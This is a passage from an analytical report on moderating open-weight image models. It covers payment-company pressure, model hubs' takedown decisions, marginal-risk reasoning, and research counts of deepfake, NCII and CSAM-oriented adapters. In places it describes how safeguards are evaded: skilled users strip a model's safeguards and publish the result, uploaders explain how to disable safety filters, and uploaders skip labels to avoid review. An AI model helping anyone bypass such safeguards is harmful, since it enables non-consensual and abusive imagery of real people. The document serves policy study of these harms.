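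Public officials can also use payment companies to get around legal limits on their own power. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried adult ads, and both companies did. A federal appeals court ruled in *Backpage.com v. Dart* that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment by using threats to suppress speech.

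Other cases involved no official order. OnlyFans, a subscription site on which many sex workers sell videos, announced in August 2021 that it would ban sexually explicit material to satisfy its banks, then dropped the plan within a week. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io removed all adult games from its search and browsing pages after campaigners complained to payment companies about games depicting sexual violence. It told developers it had acted too urgently to give them notice. Mastercard denied requiring game sites to restrict any content. But Valve, which had removed some adult games from its larger shop, Steam, that month, said payment firms had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Developers affected by such removals can't easily tell who made the decision or where to appeal.

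Supporters of payment pressure reply that courts are slow, while an abusive video can spread within hours, and that a company shouldn't have to earn fees from unlawful material. They can also point to rules that focus on consent rather than sexual content. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to ensure the sites verify the age and identity of people who upload or appear in videos, review material before publication and handle complaints within seven business days. The American Civil Liberties Union still asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the policy in 2023, saying it harmed lawful sex workers.

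The reply is strongest for rules that identify a specific violation and give a site the chance to correct it. It is much weaker for a case like that of itch.io, which feared losing payments and hid lawful work along with the games that had prompted the complaints. The British piracy blocks also show that pressure on intermediaries can go through the courts, since judges authorised the blocks and the orders still reached almost the whole market.

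### A file that needs no supplier

Payment pressure worked best against sellers who needed a steady income, had few banks to choose from and lost time and money when they moved. The pressure also had to be sustained, as the contrast between software and drug sellers shows. Site blocking depended less on the target's circumstances, since visitors to a pirate site didn't have to pay anything, but it worked only when courts closed enough familiar routes at once to make another hard to find.

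None of the conditions that make payment pressure work apply to a person who runs an open-weight model at home. The model costs little to run beyond a computer and electricity, so the user needs no income from it, and the file still works after the site that provided it shuts down. Anyone who loses the file can download another copy for free if one is still online.

Search removal and site blocking can still affect people who don't yet have the model file, but there are fewer opportunities to do so than with piracy. Someone who watches pirated films looks for a new one each time and may run into a blocked site on every search, whereas someone who downloads a model once can produce any number of images with it. They may return to a hub for adapters, but they don't need to if they can train their own at home.

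Businesses built on the same models remain more exposed to action by payment companies. Nudification services that charge by card need a payment company, as the spam-advertised shops did. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 partly because of pressure from payment processors.

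## Whether lessons from moderating posts carry over to models

When Civitai banned models of real people, its moderators had to judge files that produce images as well as the images themselves. Companies learned most of what they know about moderation from posts, which a reviewer can look at, compare with a rule and delete. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate because a model contains content and is also a tool.

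### A model as content and as a tool

Users can sometimes extract parts of a model's training data, even though the model doesn't store that data as separate files. Gorwa and Veale cite a finding that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine what it learned into something that wasn't in the data, such as a real person's voice saying words they never said. Similarly, an adapter can reproduce someone's face in pictures of new scenes.

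A reviewer who opens a model file sees only numbers and has to run the model to find out what it can produce. Even a hundred harmless results don't rule out a forbidden one on the next attempt. The hub often has no access to the training data, and even a complete list of training images might not reveal what the model will make from them. Gorwa and Veale therefore warn that a hub may discover a problem only after many people have started using the model. Hash matching helps little, because a small amount of further training changes the file's hash.

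It is also unclear when a model counts as the content it can produce. Gorwa and Veale compare memorised material to a compressed file. On this comparison, hosting a model amounts to hosting any picture that anyone can easily extract from it. British law on CSAM already covers data that someone could convert into an indecent image. For intimate images of adults, Gorwa and Veale ask whether a model becomes equivalent to an image when someone supplies a suitable prompt with it, or as soon as it can produce one. The second answer would cover many general image models that most people use lawfully.

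The harm a model does as a tool depends on what people do with it after downloading it. Gorwa and Veale describe three possible grounds for removing one:

| Ground for removal | What the moderator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The title, description and documentation | An uploader can write a bland description |
| Actual misuse | Evidence of what users did | Most use happens away from the hub |
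| Potential use | A forecast based on the model's abilities | Many lawful general models could also be misused |

Intended use is the easiest to judge. Judging the other two requires monitoring and foresight. Social media companies need these only for unusual decisions, such as whether a politician's account could contribute to violence offline, but a model hub needs them for any capable model.

Ordinary moderation still works on the material around a model, such as titles, sample images and comments. An uploader who wants an audience usually has to advertise what the model does. A hub that relies on this material will mostly catch models whose purpose is obvious.

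### Copies that keep producing images

Deleting a post doesn't destroy the copies people have saved, but other sites can recognise an unchanged copy of a picture by its hash and block it. Hash matching doesn't catch the new pictures that a saved model keeps producing, because their hashes aren't on any blocklist.

Developers and hubs can stop further downloads from their own sites, but users can still pass the file to each other, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Late removal is therefore less effective for models than for posts. Deleting a post after a month still prevents every later view on that site, but anyone who downloaded a model before a hub removed it can keep using it for years. A hub achieves most by checking a model at upload, although it then has the least information about how people will use it.

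### Whether moderation is futile once capable models are public

The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument applies to hubs as well as developers. Capable image models are already public, and a user needs only one hub that hosts what the others refuse. A careful hub may lose users to a careless one. The careful hub's rules also burden lawful users, while those likely to do the most harm are the most willing to look elsewhere.

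Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this argument for NCII. Many prominent image models can run on an iPhone or a laptop, so they think it is generally infeasible to stop these models from spreading. They also expect people to keep misusing models that have already been released, even if later ones have robust safeguards.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that friction reduces the total amount of abuse even if some people get around it. The piracy research supports this only indirectly, but they also argue that safeguards can prevent accidental misuse, keep abusive tools from becoming normal and let the law target people who deliberately circumvent them.

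They also argue that early choices have lasting effects, citing LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images released in March 2022. A researcher reported CSAM in it in December 2023, and its creators released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained widely used image models on the original. This is a good reason to take care before a release, but it also shows that a later correction can do little about models people already have.

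Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine a similar argument from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones, arguing that doing so would add little to the overall risk. Williams and colleagues reply that misuse would stay the same only if malicious users knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

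The first two conditions also matter for hubs. A teenager who finds nothing on a well-known hub may not know where else to look, or may not own a computer that can run a downloaded model, whereas a member of a forum devoted to making sexual deepfakes can ask the other members for help. The futility argument is therefore much more convincing for committed users than for casual ones.

The wide availability of open-weight models can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes their spread as inevitable and treats this as a reason to make them safer and prepare society for the risks.

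### An invented example

How much a removal achieves depends partly on whether we count users or images. In an invented example, 600 casual users make 2 abusive images each, and 400 committed users make 50 each. The casual users are most of the users but make only 1,200 of the 21,200 images. The table compares three possible outcomes of a removal.

| Outcome of the removal | Fall in people making images | Fall in images |
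|---|---|---|
| All casual users stop | 60% | 6% |
| All casual users stop, but half return when someone shares an easy-to-use copy | 30% | 3% |
| All casual users stop and committed users make a tenth fewer images | 60% | 15% |

In the first case, the removal stopped most of the people involved but left about 94% of the images, so its supporters and critics are both right. In the third case, slowing the committed users by a tenth prevents 2,000 images, more than stopping every casual user does.

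A third measure is the number of victims. Suppose each casual user targets one person, each committed user targets five, and nobody is targeted twice. Stopping the casual users would then protect 600 of 2,600 people, or 23%. A school trying to protect its pupils would care most about the number of victims, while a hotline whose analysts have to assess every image would care more about the number of images.

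The split between casual and committed users is unknown, but it is plausibly very uneven, since a small core of members wrote most of the posts on Kiwi Farms.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that skilled people can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users can then run the altered model without doing the difficult work themselves. Removing the altered model from a hub may not affect the person who made it, but it makes the model harder for less skilled users to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes removal from hubs as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but not for motivated ones.

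### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. A language model that repeats information from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the information is dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The analyst then looks for evidence of additional harm, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that the gaps made these studies insufficient on their own to show that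 open-weight models had increased the risk, but didn't make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues themselves applied the method to NCII. People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others, and by 2020 a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open-weight models could be trained to depict a particular person, and someone without expertise could then use the trained version. Real cases had already caused clear harm, and defences looked difficult. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was "considerable".

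By contrast, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had effective tools and defenders could use the same models. They made that judgement in February 2024, and models have since become far more capable.

The idea has since become common in the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats higher marginal risk as one reason for a company's safety framework to cover a particular danger. When OpenAI prepared to release the weights of its gpt-oss language models in 2025, its researchers compared them with models already available, including the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. They explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because they could do so little after releasing the models.

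A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already includes the most dangerous models available. A new image model might make abuse much easier than it was with Photoshop, but add almost nothing compared with last year's image models. If developers always use the newer baseline, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If each of ten releases increased the number of abusive images by 5%, the total would rise by 63%.

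Developers haven't settled on a baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines, which makes a gradual increase in overall risk harder to notice. Comparison with competitors can also let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

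A hub that hosts thousands of similar adapters faces the same problem. One more adapter for making sexual images will nearly always add very little to what is already on the internet, but the only adapter trained on a particular woman's photographs may add a great deal of risk for her. For NCII, the baseline should include what people could already do to the person depicted, as well as what image models can do in general.

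### The case for openness

Marginal risk is only one part of deciding whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh harm against the benefits of a release, or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Kamachee and colleagues, despite the abuse they document, don't conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good.

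Much of the research on how models work and how to make them safer requires the weights. Hosted services also retire old models, so other scientists can't repeat earlier experiments. The services' filters can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of abusive speech online. But some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models don't usually publish.

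Running a model locally protects privacy because a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to another company. It also prevents the developer from seeing abuse. A rule that required all use to pass through a monitored service would remove that obstacle, but it would also remove the privacy protection.

Open weights also help smaller companies compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 language models would have cost about $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions. Anyone who starts from a finished model avoids most of this expense and can adapt the model to a language or profession that large companies neglect. But the market for the chips and computing power behind these models remains highly concentrated.

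Adults can have lawful reasons to make sexual images, and a hosted service may forbid them all because that is simpler than checking consent. Kamachee and colleagues accept that sexual image models could have consensual and ethical uses, but say these would require serious efforts to prevent abuse and training data collected with consent. The payment disputes over adult games and videos show how easily lawful material can disappear when a few companies try to limit their risk.

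Supporters of openness see a wider danger in that kind of control. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for all its users, whereas people with the weights can make different choices. But open weights don't entirely prevent concentration of control, because most people still need somewhere to find the files. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face, the largest general model hub, as a potential chokepoint for AI policy. A hub that many people rely on is useful for stopping abuse, but that reliance also gives its owner power over lawful users. The hub's sale to the chip maker Nvidia, which Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, would give one of the industry's most powerful companies control of that chokepoint.

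These benefits don't apply equally to every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against a single rule for open-weight models because even the ten most downloaded differ greatly in abilities and risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that reducing the risks could help preserve the benefits by avoiding a backlash against openness.

The case for openness is strongest for general models, and restricting their release would sacrifice many of its benefits. That case offers almost no reason to host an adapter built to make sexual images of a particular woman without her consent. Kapoor and colleagues similarly describe a crackdown on distributing models tailored to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as feasible and warranted. A general model for adult images is harder to judge, because some people use it lawfully and others use it on photographs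 of classmates. A moderator may not be able to tell which use is more common, even if the model's description is accurate.

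## Counts of abusive models on public model hubs

Outsiders can count the models on public hubs because uploaders have to list a model there for strangers to find it. Researchers seldom run the models they count, since that could mean creating abusive images of real people. They rely mainly on the model card (the name, tags, description and sample pictures published with the file), so their totals measure what uploaders advertise. Published counts of models of real people alone range from 935 to more than 34,000.

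### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. There were 34,439, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times in total. About 80% were LoRA adapters. Uploaders applied the celebrity tag loosely. Over 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

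In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached nearly the same number with a different method. They collected records of more than 40 million images and 231,252 models published on Civitai over the same two years, and found 33,804 adapters that carried a separate flag for real people, about 15% of all adapters. Software picked out the names, and a language model inferred each person's profession and country. They then dropped uncertain cases, fictional characters and adapters trained on several people, which left 16,078 individuals. Actors were the largest group, followed among women by pornographic performers.

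The close match shows that the total doesn't depend on one tag. It is weaker evidence that the labels were accurate, because both studies used labels from the same hub, probably for many of the same models.

The widely quoted finding that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, left out those with few downloads, and judged the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and the 96% figure is a share of these. The sample doesn't represent every model on the two hubs, but the imbalance also appears among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 of which depicted women.

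It is less clear how many of these models were meant for making sexual images. In the hand-labelled sample, only 257 of the models of real people, about 12%, met the researchers' test for sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. In the larger set, about 15% had a tag suggesting sexual appeal, but fewer than 1% had one for nudity or explicit material. Uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, because Civitai then allowed models of real people but not sexual pictures of them. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that anyone depicted had consented, so the 34,439 are best described as models of real people made without evident consent. An unknown share of them were used to make NCII.

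### How a classifier reads model cards

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs for a much wider range of models, with data up to May 2026. They combined everything that any of seven hubs' policies prohibited or restricted into a list of 17 uses. The eighth, an archive of models from other sites, publishes no rules.

The researchers then searched the hubs with 99 keywords taken from the policies and found 42,906 candidates. An automated check of the model cards kept 28,948 that clearly turned text into images. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score how strongly each card suggested each of the 17 uses, and kept only labels with the highest score. This left 23,947 models advertised for at least one restricted use, of which 22,806 were LoRA adapters and 1,141 were complete models.

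Two people labelled a random sample of 500 of the 28,948 models by hand to measure the classifier's errors. They agreed with 88% of the classifier's labels (its precision), and the classifier found 94% of the labels they had assigned (its recall).

If those rates applied to whole models, about 2,800 of the 23,947 would be false alarms, and the classifier would have missed about 1,400 others, making the corrected total about 22,500. This estimate is rough because one model can have several labels and the rates may refer to labels. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total, but a hub that deleted every model on the list would wrongly remove about one in eight of them and still miss some that broke the rules.

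The errors also affect some categories more than others. False alarms often came from warnings and disclaimers. For example, the classifier labelled one model as a tool for political misinformation when its uploader had discouraged using it for political manipulation. Missed models often had unusual or deliberately misspelled names of real people or copyrighted characters, so the count of real-person models is probably too low. The count of models advertised for sexual images of minors could be too high if the classifier misread cards that forbid such images, or too low if uploaders disguised what they were offering. A random sample of 500 would contain about 16 to 20 models from either category, too few to estimate its error rate reliably.

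The 94% recall covers only models that Wang and colleagues' keywords had found and that had passed the check for text-to-image models, so it doesn't mean that they found 94% of the abusive models on the eight hubs. In a separate test, that check missed about 10% of text-to-image models.

The claims in a model card can also be exaggerated, so the researchers tested 170 of the models and 18 of the base models behind them on 34 harmful prompts. Another AI model scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised use, the specialised models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the base models. The advertising was mostly accurate, but the modest gap means the general base models could already produce much of the same material. Wang and colleagues left general models out of their count because nobody had advertised them for a prohibited use.

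### What the totals include

The headline figure of 23,947 covers far more than sexual abuse. The table gives the largest categories and those most relevant to NCII and CSAM. The shares add up to more than 100% because most of the models had several labels.

| Advertised use | Models | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, camera angles or props | 17,499 | 73% |
| Explicit anatomy, bodily fluids or fetishes | 9,623 | 40% |
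| Infringement of intellectual property | 9,065 | 38% |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 | 25% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5% |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4% |
| Likeness of a real person | 935 | 4% |

Much of the total results from how the count defines an abusive model. A model counts if any of the seven hubs restricts its advertised use, even if the hub that carries it does not. Only three of the seven restrict the largest category, sexualised poses, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face is among them. Many of the models counted on Civitai may therefore have been allowed under Civitai's rules. The count also gives equal weight to an adapter for drawing a copyrighted cartoon character and an adapter made from a private person's photographs.

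Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately. About 41% of the entries were copies that hubs had mirrored from elsewhere. This is a sensible way to measure how many listings a moderator would face, but it overstates the number of distinct models. The researchers call their total a lower bound because it leaves out models with disguised purposes. It is a reasonable lower bound for listings that meet their definition, but not for models that can produce NCII or CSAM, because so many of the entries concern something else.

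Wang and colleagues' 935 real-person models and the 34,439 from 2024 were counted differently, so the gap doesn't establish that such models declined by 97%. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues relied on keyword searches and a classifier that often missed names. Civitai also banned models of real people between the two studies, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these two counts.

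Other figures about hubs need similar care. Wagner and Cetinic report that the share of Civitai images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They counted every image above the mildest of five ratings, and the second-mildest covers revealing clothing and some violence as well as sexual material. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often used as coded references to abusive material and got more than 26,000 results. They caution that such a word in a model's name is not a clear sign of its purpose.

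### Paid requests for models

Upload counts are a poor measure of what people want from the hubs. Civitai users can post "bounties", offering the site's virtual currency to whoever makes a requested item. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 public bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for LoRA adapters, about twice as many as were for images.

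The researchers classed 48% of the bounties as adult material. They then used a language model again to find bounties for depictions of real people, and a person checked every one it flagged. For bounties with milder sample images, the model received both the text and the images, and the reviewer rejected 16 of its 315 flags. The model refused to process the most explicit images, so for bounties with adult images the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions. The reviewer rejected 7 of those 31 flags. The model's flags were therefore wrong 5% of the time with images and 23% of the time without them, though the second figure is based on very few cases. The researchers did not check all the unflagged bounties, so the study may have missed some that sought depictions of real people.

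There were 323 confirmed requests for images or models of real people, about 7% of all bounties. Of these, 289 targeted women, most often actresses. Only 24 were openly for adult material. Four requesters said the person was themselves or their spouse, which nobody could verify. In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

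Eighty-four percent of all bounties ended in an award. The average payment for adult material was $6, and recorded payments for all bounties came to about $27,000. The true total was higher because some buyers paid extra outside the system. Even so, the market seems too small for payment pressure alone to stop it. The low price also means that someone with no technical skill could commission an adapter for a few dollars.

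### How concentrated the supply is

The case for treating hubs and developers as bottlenecks depends on how concentrated the supply is, and the evidence for concentration is strongest for hubs. Of the roughly 2,080 real-person models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, about 90% were on Civitai and the rest were on Hugging Face. In the broader count by Wang and colleagues, Civitai had 45% of the listings, the archive had 35%, LiblibAI, the next largest, had 7%, and Hugging Face had less than 3%.

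*From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study of a 4chan board, found 1,451 links to models that their publishers described as sexual, and 98.7% of these models were available through a single archive. The archive depends on other hubs for its models, and 69% of its listings named Civitai as a source. Civitai's decisions about which uploads to allow therefore influence most of the supply that the researchers could see, though copies may stay in the archive after Civitai removes the originals.

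The models are less concentrated among uploaders than among hubs. The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts. The busiest account uploaded 975, fewer than 3% of the total, and 1,397 accounts uploaded only one each, together about 4%. The remaining accounts, about 1,400, uploaded an average of 23 models each. A hub that wanted to reduce the supply by banning uploaders would therefore have to ban hundreds of regular contributors, which is feasible for a company of Civitai's size but requires continuous work.

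Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among 7,372 accounts, 14 of which had each uploaded more than 100 models. Among users who posted bounties for real people, the most active fifth posted 56% of those bounties.

Counting accounts separately can miss cooperation between them. Wang and colleagues grouped models whose cards shared outside links or referred to one another, and found 398 groups containing 5,090 models. The largest group had 668 models on three hubs, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters. Nearly all of these models pointed to the same order form and to a list of 914 completed commissions. A hub that checks such links could find related accounts that it would miss by reviewing one model at a time.

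The supply also depends on a small number of base models. About 92% of the listings in the study by Wang and colleagues named their base model. Of those, 86% used a version of Stable Diffusion or a model family derived from Stable Diffusion XL. Black Forest Labs' Flux family, first released in August 2024, accounted for another 9%.

These shares vary with the kind of model and the hub. Flux was the base for 61% of the real-person models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, although it had been available for only a few months. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 image adapters of all kinds on one large hosting platform and found that 69% were for Flux. The broader count by Wang and colleagues includes many models of fictional characters, for which older model families remain popular.

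Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video generators, chosen because each had a model downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the previous month. In late 2025 they searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models, and counted the results with and without sexual content. The table shows the share that belonged to Wan 2.x, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

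| What the researchers counted | Share of sexual results | Share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 40% | 16% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

On Reddit, Stable Video Diffusion made up 46% of the sexual results, slightly more than Wan, and the two families together made up 86%. The 94% for videos on Civitai is less striking than it looks because only four of the ten families had any figures for that measure, and Wan was almost as dominant among videos without sexual content. People there seem to have chosen Wan mainly because it was a popular video model. On Reddit, however, Wan's share of sexual results was two and a half times its share of other results.

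These are counts of search results, not separate videos, and a short name such as "Wan" or "Cosmos" can match unrelated posts. Kamachee and colleagues had to assume that models popular for sexual content in general are also popular for NCII, because searching for NCII would have raised legal and ethical problems. The assumption is plausible for realistic video but unproven.

Although adapters are concentrated on a few base models, the developers of those models have little control over versions they have already released. Adapters generally work only with the base model they were made for or its close relatives, so a community that moves to a new model family has to rebuild much of its collection. A developer's choices before releasing the next popular model could therefore affect thousands of later adapters.

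### What the counts miss

All these studies omit models that people keep or share privately, such as those for making CSAM that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark-web forum. They also omit models that a hub had already deleted, unless someone had copied them to a site the researchers searched.

The counts miss models with an undisclosed purpose, but some adapter files contain a record of their training. Wagner and Cetinic looked for such records in the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai. Among the items with readable training captions, about half had at least one sexual term, 5.6% had a term for sexualised images of young children, and 2.1% had a term referring to rape. Software had often written the captions using a vocabulary from an anime website, so a term doesn't prove that a model can produce realistic abuse. However, a hub may find warning signs in the file that are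 missing from the model's public description.

This method works for only a minority of adapters. Africa and colleagues found detailed training records in 21% of the adapters they examined. Another 45% came from software that recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one activation word.

A count of single files also misses what people do by combining them. *Evaluation without Generation*, a 2026 study on detecting harmful adapters, points out that an adapter's abilities depend on how someone uses it. A user can load one adapter for a person's face and another for sexual content, and neither has to be advertised for NCII, so a classifier that judged every model card perfectly could still underestimate the supply.

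Download figures are an equally poor guide to the number of abusive images. One person may download the same file several times, or download it and never use it for abuse, while another may make thousands of images from a single copy. Some companies run these models for customers, who can make images without downloading anything. Hugging Face shows only the past month's downloads, whereas Civitai shows the total since upload, so researchers can't compare the two directly. The 14.9 million downloads of celebrity models show that many people could easily obtain them, but the number of sexual images made with them could be far smaller or larger.

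## How model hubs have decided what to remove, and what happened next

Individual cases show what a hub did when someone objected to a model and where the model went afterwards, which counts of the models hubs carried at one moment do not. Gorwa and Veale provide the best record for the years up to 2023, tracing decisions at Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub through the companies' rules and public discussions. Journalists and other researchers have followed the later cases.

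### GPT-4chan and Hugging Face's first rules

In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board. He called the result GPT-4chan, used it to post over 30,000 messages on the board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on a web page. A student who tested it with harmless tweets got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

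Hugging Face had no content policy for a model like GPT-4chan. Three days after the upload, chief executive Clément Delangue criticised the experiment on the model's discussion page, but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the web demonstration and one-click deployment. Those conditions would have deterred casual visitors, but not anyone who knew how to run a downloaded model. Staff looked for a licence or access check that would limit the model to research, couldn't find one, and blocked all downloads. One user objected that "a model is a tool". The objection had some merit, since researchers could have used the model to study or detect hate speech.

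The company's 2021 terms let it remove anything it had "a concern" about. In August 2022 it set standards for comments and discussions, but only asked for feedback on how to treat models and datasets. A revision in June 2023 put everything on the site under one list of restricted content, which included sexual material made without the consent of the people shown, all sexual material involving minors, and code designed to break into computers. Gorwa and Veale point out that some items on the list depend on what a model was designed for and others on what people have done with it. This gives staff wide discretion but makes their decisions hard to predict.

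### GitHub's two deepfake decisions

GitHub had faced similar questions earlier about a popular program it hosted for replacing one person's face with another's in video. The developers forbade "inappropriate" uses in their notes, and in 2018 GitHub apparently limited downloads to people who had logged in, then dropped the requirement the next year. Some contributors used anonymous second accounts, which is unusual on GitHub because programmers there build a reputation from their work. This suggests that they expected people to misuse the program.

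In 2019 a program that turned photographs of clothed women into nude images appeared on GitHub. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other users posted copies and a reverse-engineered version. After users reported these, GitHub disabled them, citing its ban on sexually obscene content. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in the autumn of 2023.

The different outcomes make sense if GitHub judged each program by its evident purpose. People used face-swapping for jokes and political satire as well as abuse, whereas the other program had only one use. But GitHub relied on a rule about pornographic content, and code isn't pornography. It later reworded the rule to cover content "associated with" sexual exploitation or abuse, which still doesn't settle whether a general-purpose program breaks the rule once people misuse it.

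### Gates, licences, labels and reports

Hubs have been reluctant to remove models that might have a legitimate use. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness brings "less risk control", and the company has developed several measures less severe than removal.

Uploaders can gate access to a model by requiring users to log in, accept a licence and hand over their contact details before they download it. Hugging Face didn't verify those details, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that the gate may be closer to "friction theatre" than to real prevention. Meta's Llama 2 models had a stricter gate, which admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list Meta supplied. But even a strict gate controls only the first download. Meta had restricted the original LLaMA to researchers, and someone soon put it on a file-sharing network.

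Licences let a hub remove a derivative that breaks the terms of its base model. Hugging Face promoted the OpenRAIL licences, whose share of its models rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to nearly 10% in January 2023. It also enforces licences that uploaders write themselves, so it can end up applying rules it might not defend. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing, because the licence of the underlying software prohibited political activities. Many countries would protect such a model's output as satire. GitHub had received a request in 2021 to remove similar programs under Chinese law, but apparently kept many of them available in Europe.

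Labels and bundled filters depend even more on the uploader's cooperation. Hugging Face marks some repositories, the folders that hold a model's files, as "Not For All Audiences". Of the repositories where Wang and colleagues found files for restricted image models, fewer than 12% had this label. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their study included the standard safety filter, and for eight of those, the uploaders explained how to turn it off.

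Hugging Face also added a way for users to flag models and other content. This works only if users can tell what a model does. In Wang and colleagues' study, about 80% of the repositories that stored archived models had no description or an empty one.

Civitai started in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, the company told him by email that it would keep the model and hold a contest for the best imitation. In 2023 it banned sexual or suggestive depictions of real people and began screening uploaded pictures with Amazon's image-recognition software. Moderators reviewed new images from models marked as representing a real person or a minor, but uploaders could avoid that review by not marking the model. The company reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

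### Civitai's stricter content rules of April 2025

Civitai made two major changes in the spring of 2025, about a month apart. On 23 April it tightened its general content rules. The next day, many Civitai models appeared on an archive that lists models from other sites.

April 2025 was the busiest month in the period Wang and colleagues studied. The archive accounted for 62% of that month's new listings of restricted models, and 79% of the archive's were dated 24 April. The archive's listings from that day therefore made up nearly half of the month's new listings across all eight hubs.

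Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. The timing makes a connection likely, but "migration" is probably the wrong word. All 8,318 of the archive's listings in the study were copies from other hubs, and a few people with suitable software could have added thousands in a day without any of the original uploaders moving. Some uploaders don't want their models copied. Four of them put strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models, partly to help them trace copies. But about 9% of all the listings linked to the same model on another hub, so other uploaders were keeping alternatives ready.

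The uploaders also don't seem to have left Civitai, where the number of new restricted models was 451 in April and 446 in May. This doesn't mean that uploaders ignored the new rules or that the rules failed, because Civitai may still have allowed many of the models that the study counted as restricted. The figures may also omit models that Civitai deleted before data collection ended in May 2026.

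Of the archive's 8,318 listings, 997 (12%) were for models no longer on Civitai. Only 5,728 listings named Civitai as a source, and the 997 are about 17% of those. Wang and colleagues describe the 997 as banned, but Civitai could have removed them at any time and under any rule. The number shows that a public copy often remains elsewhere after one hub bans a model, but it doesn't measure how much the April change achieved.

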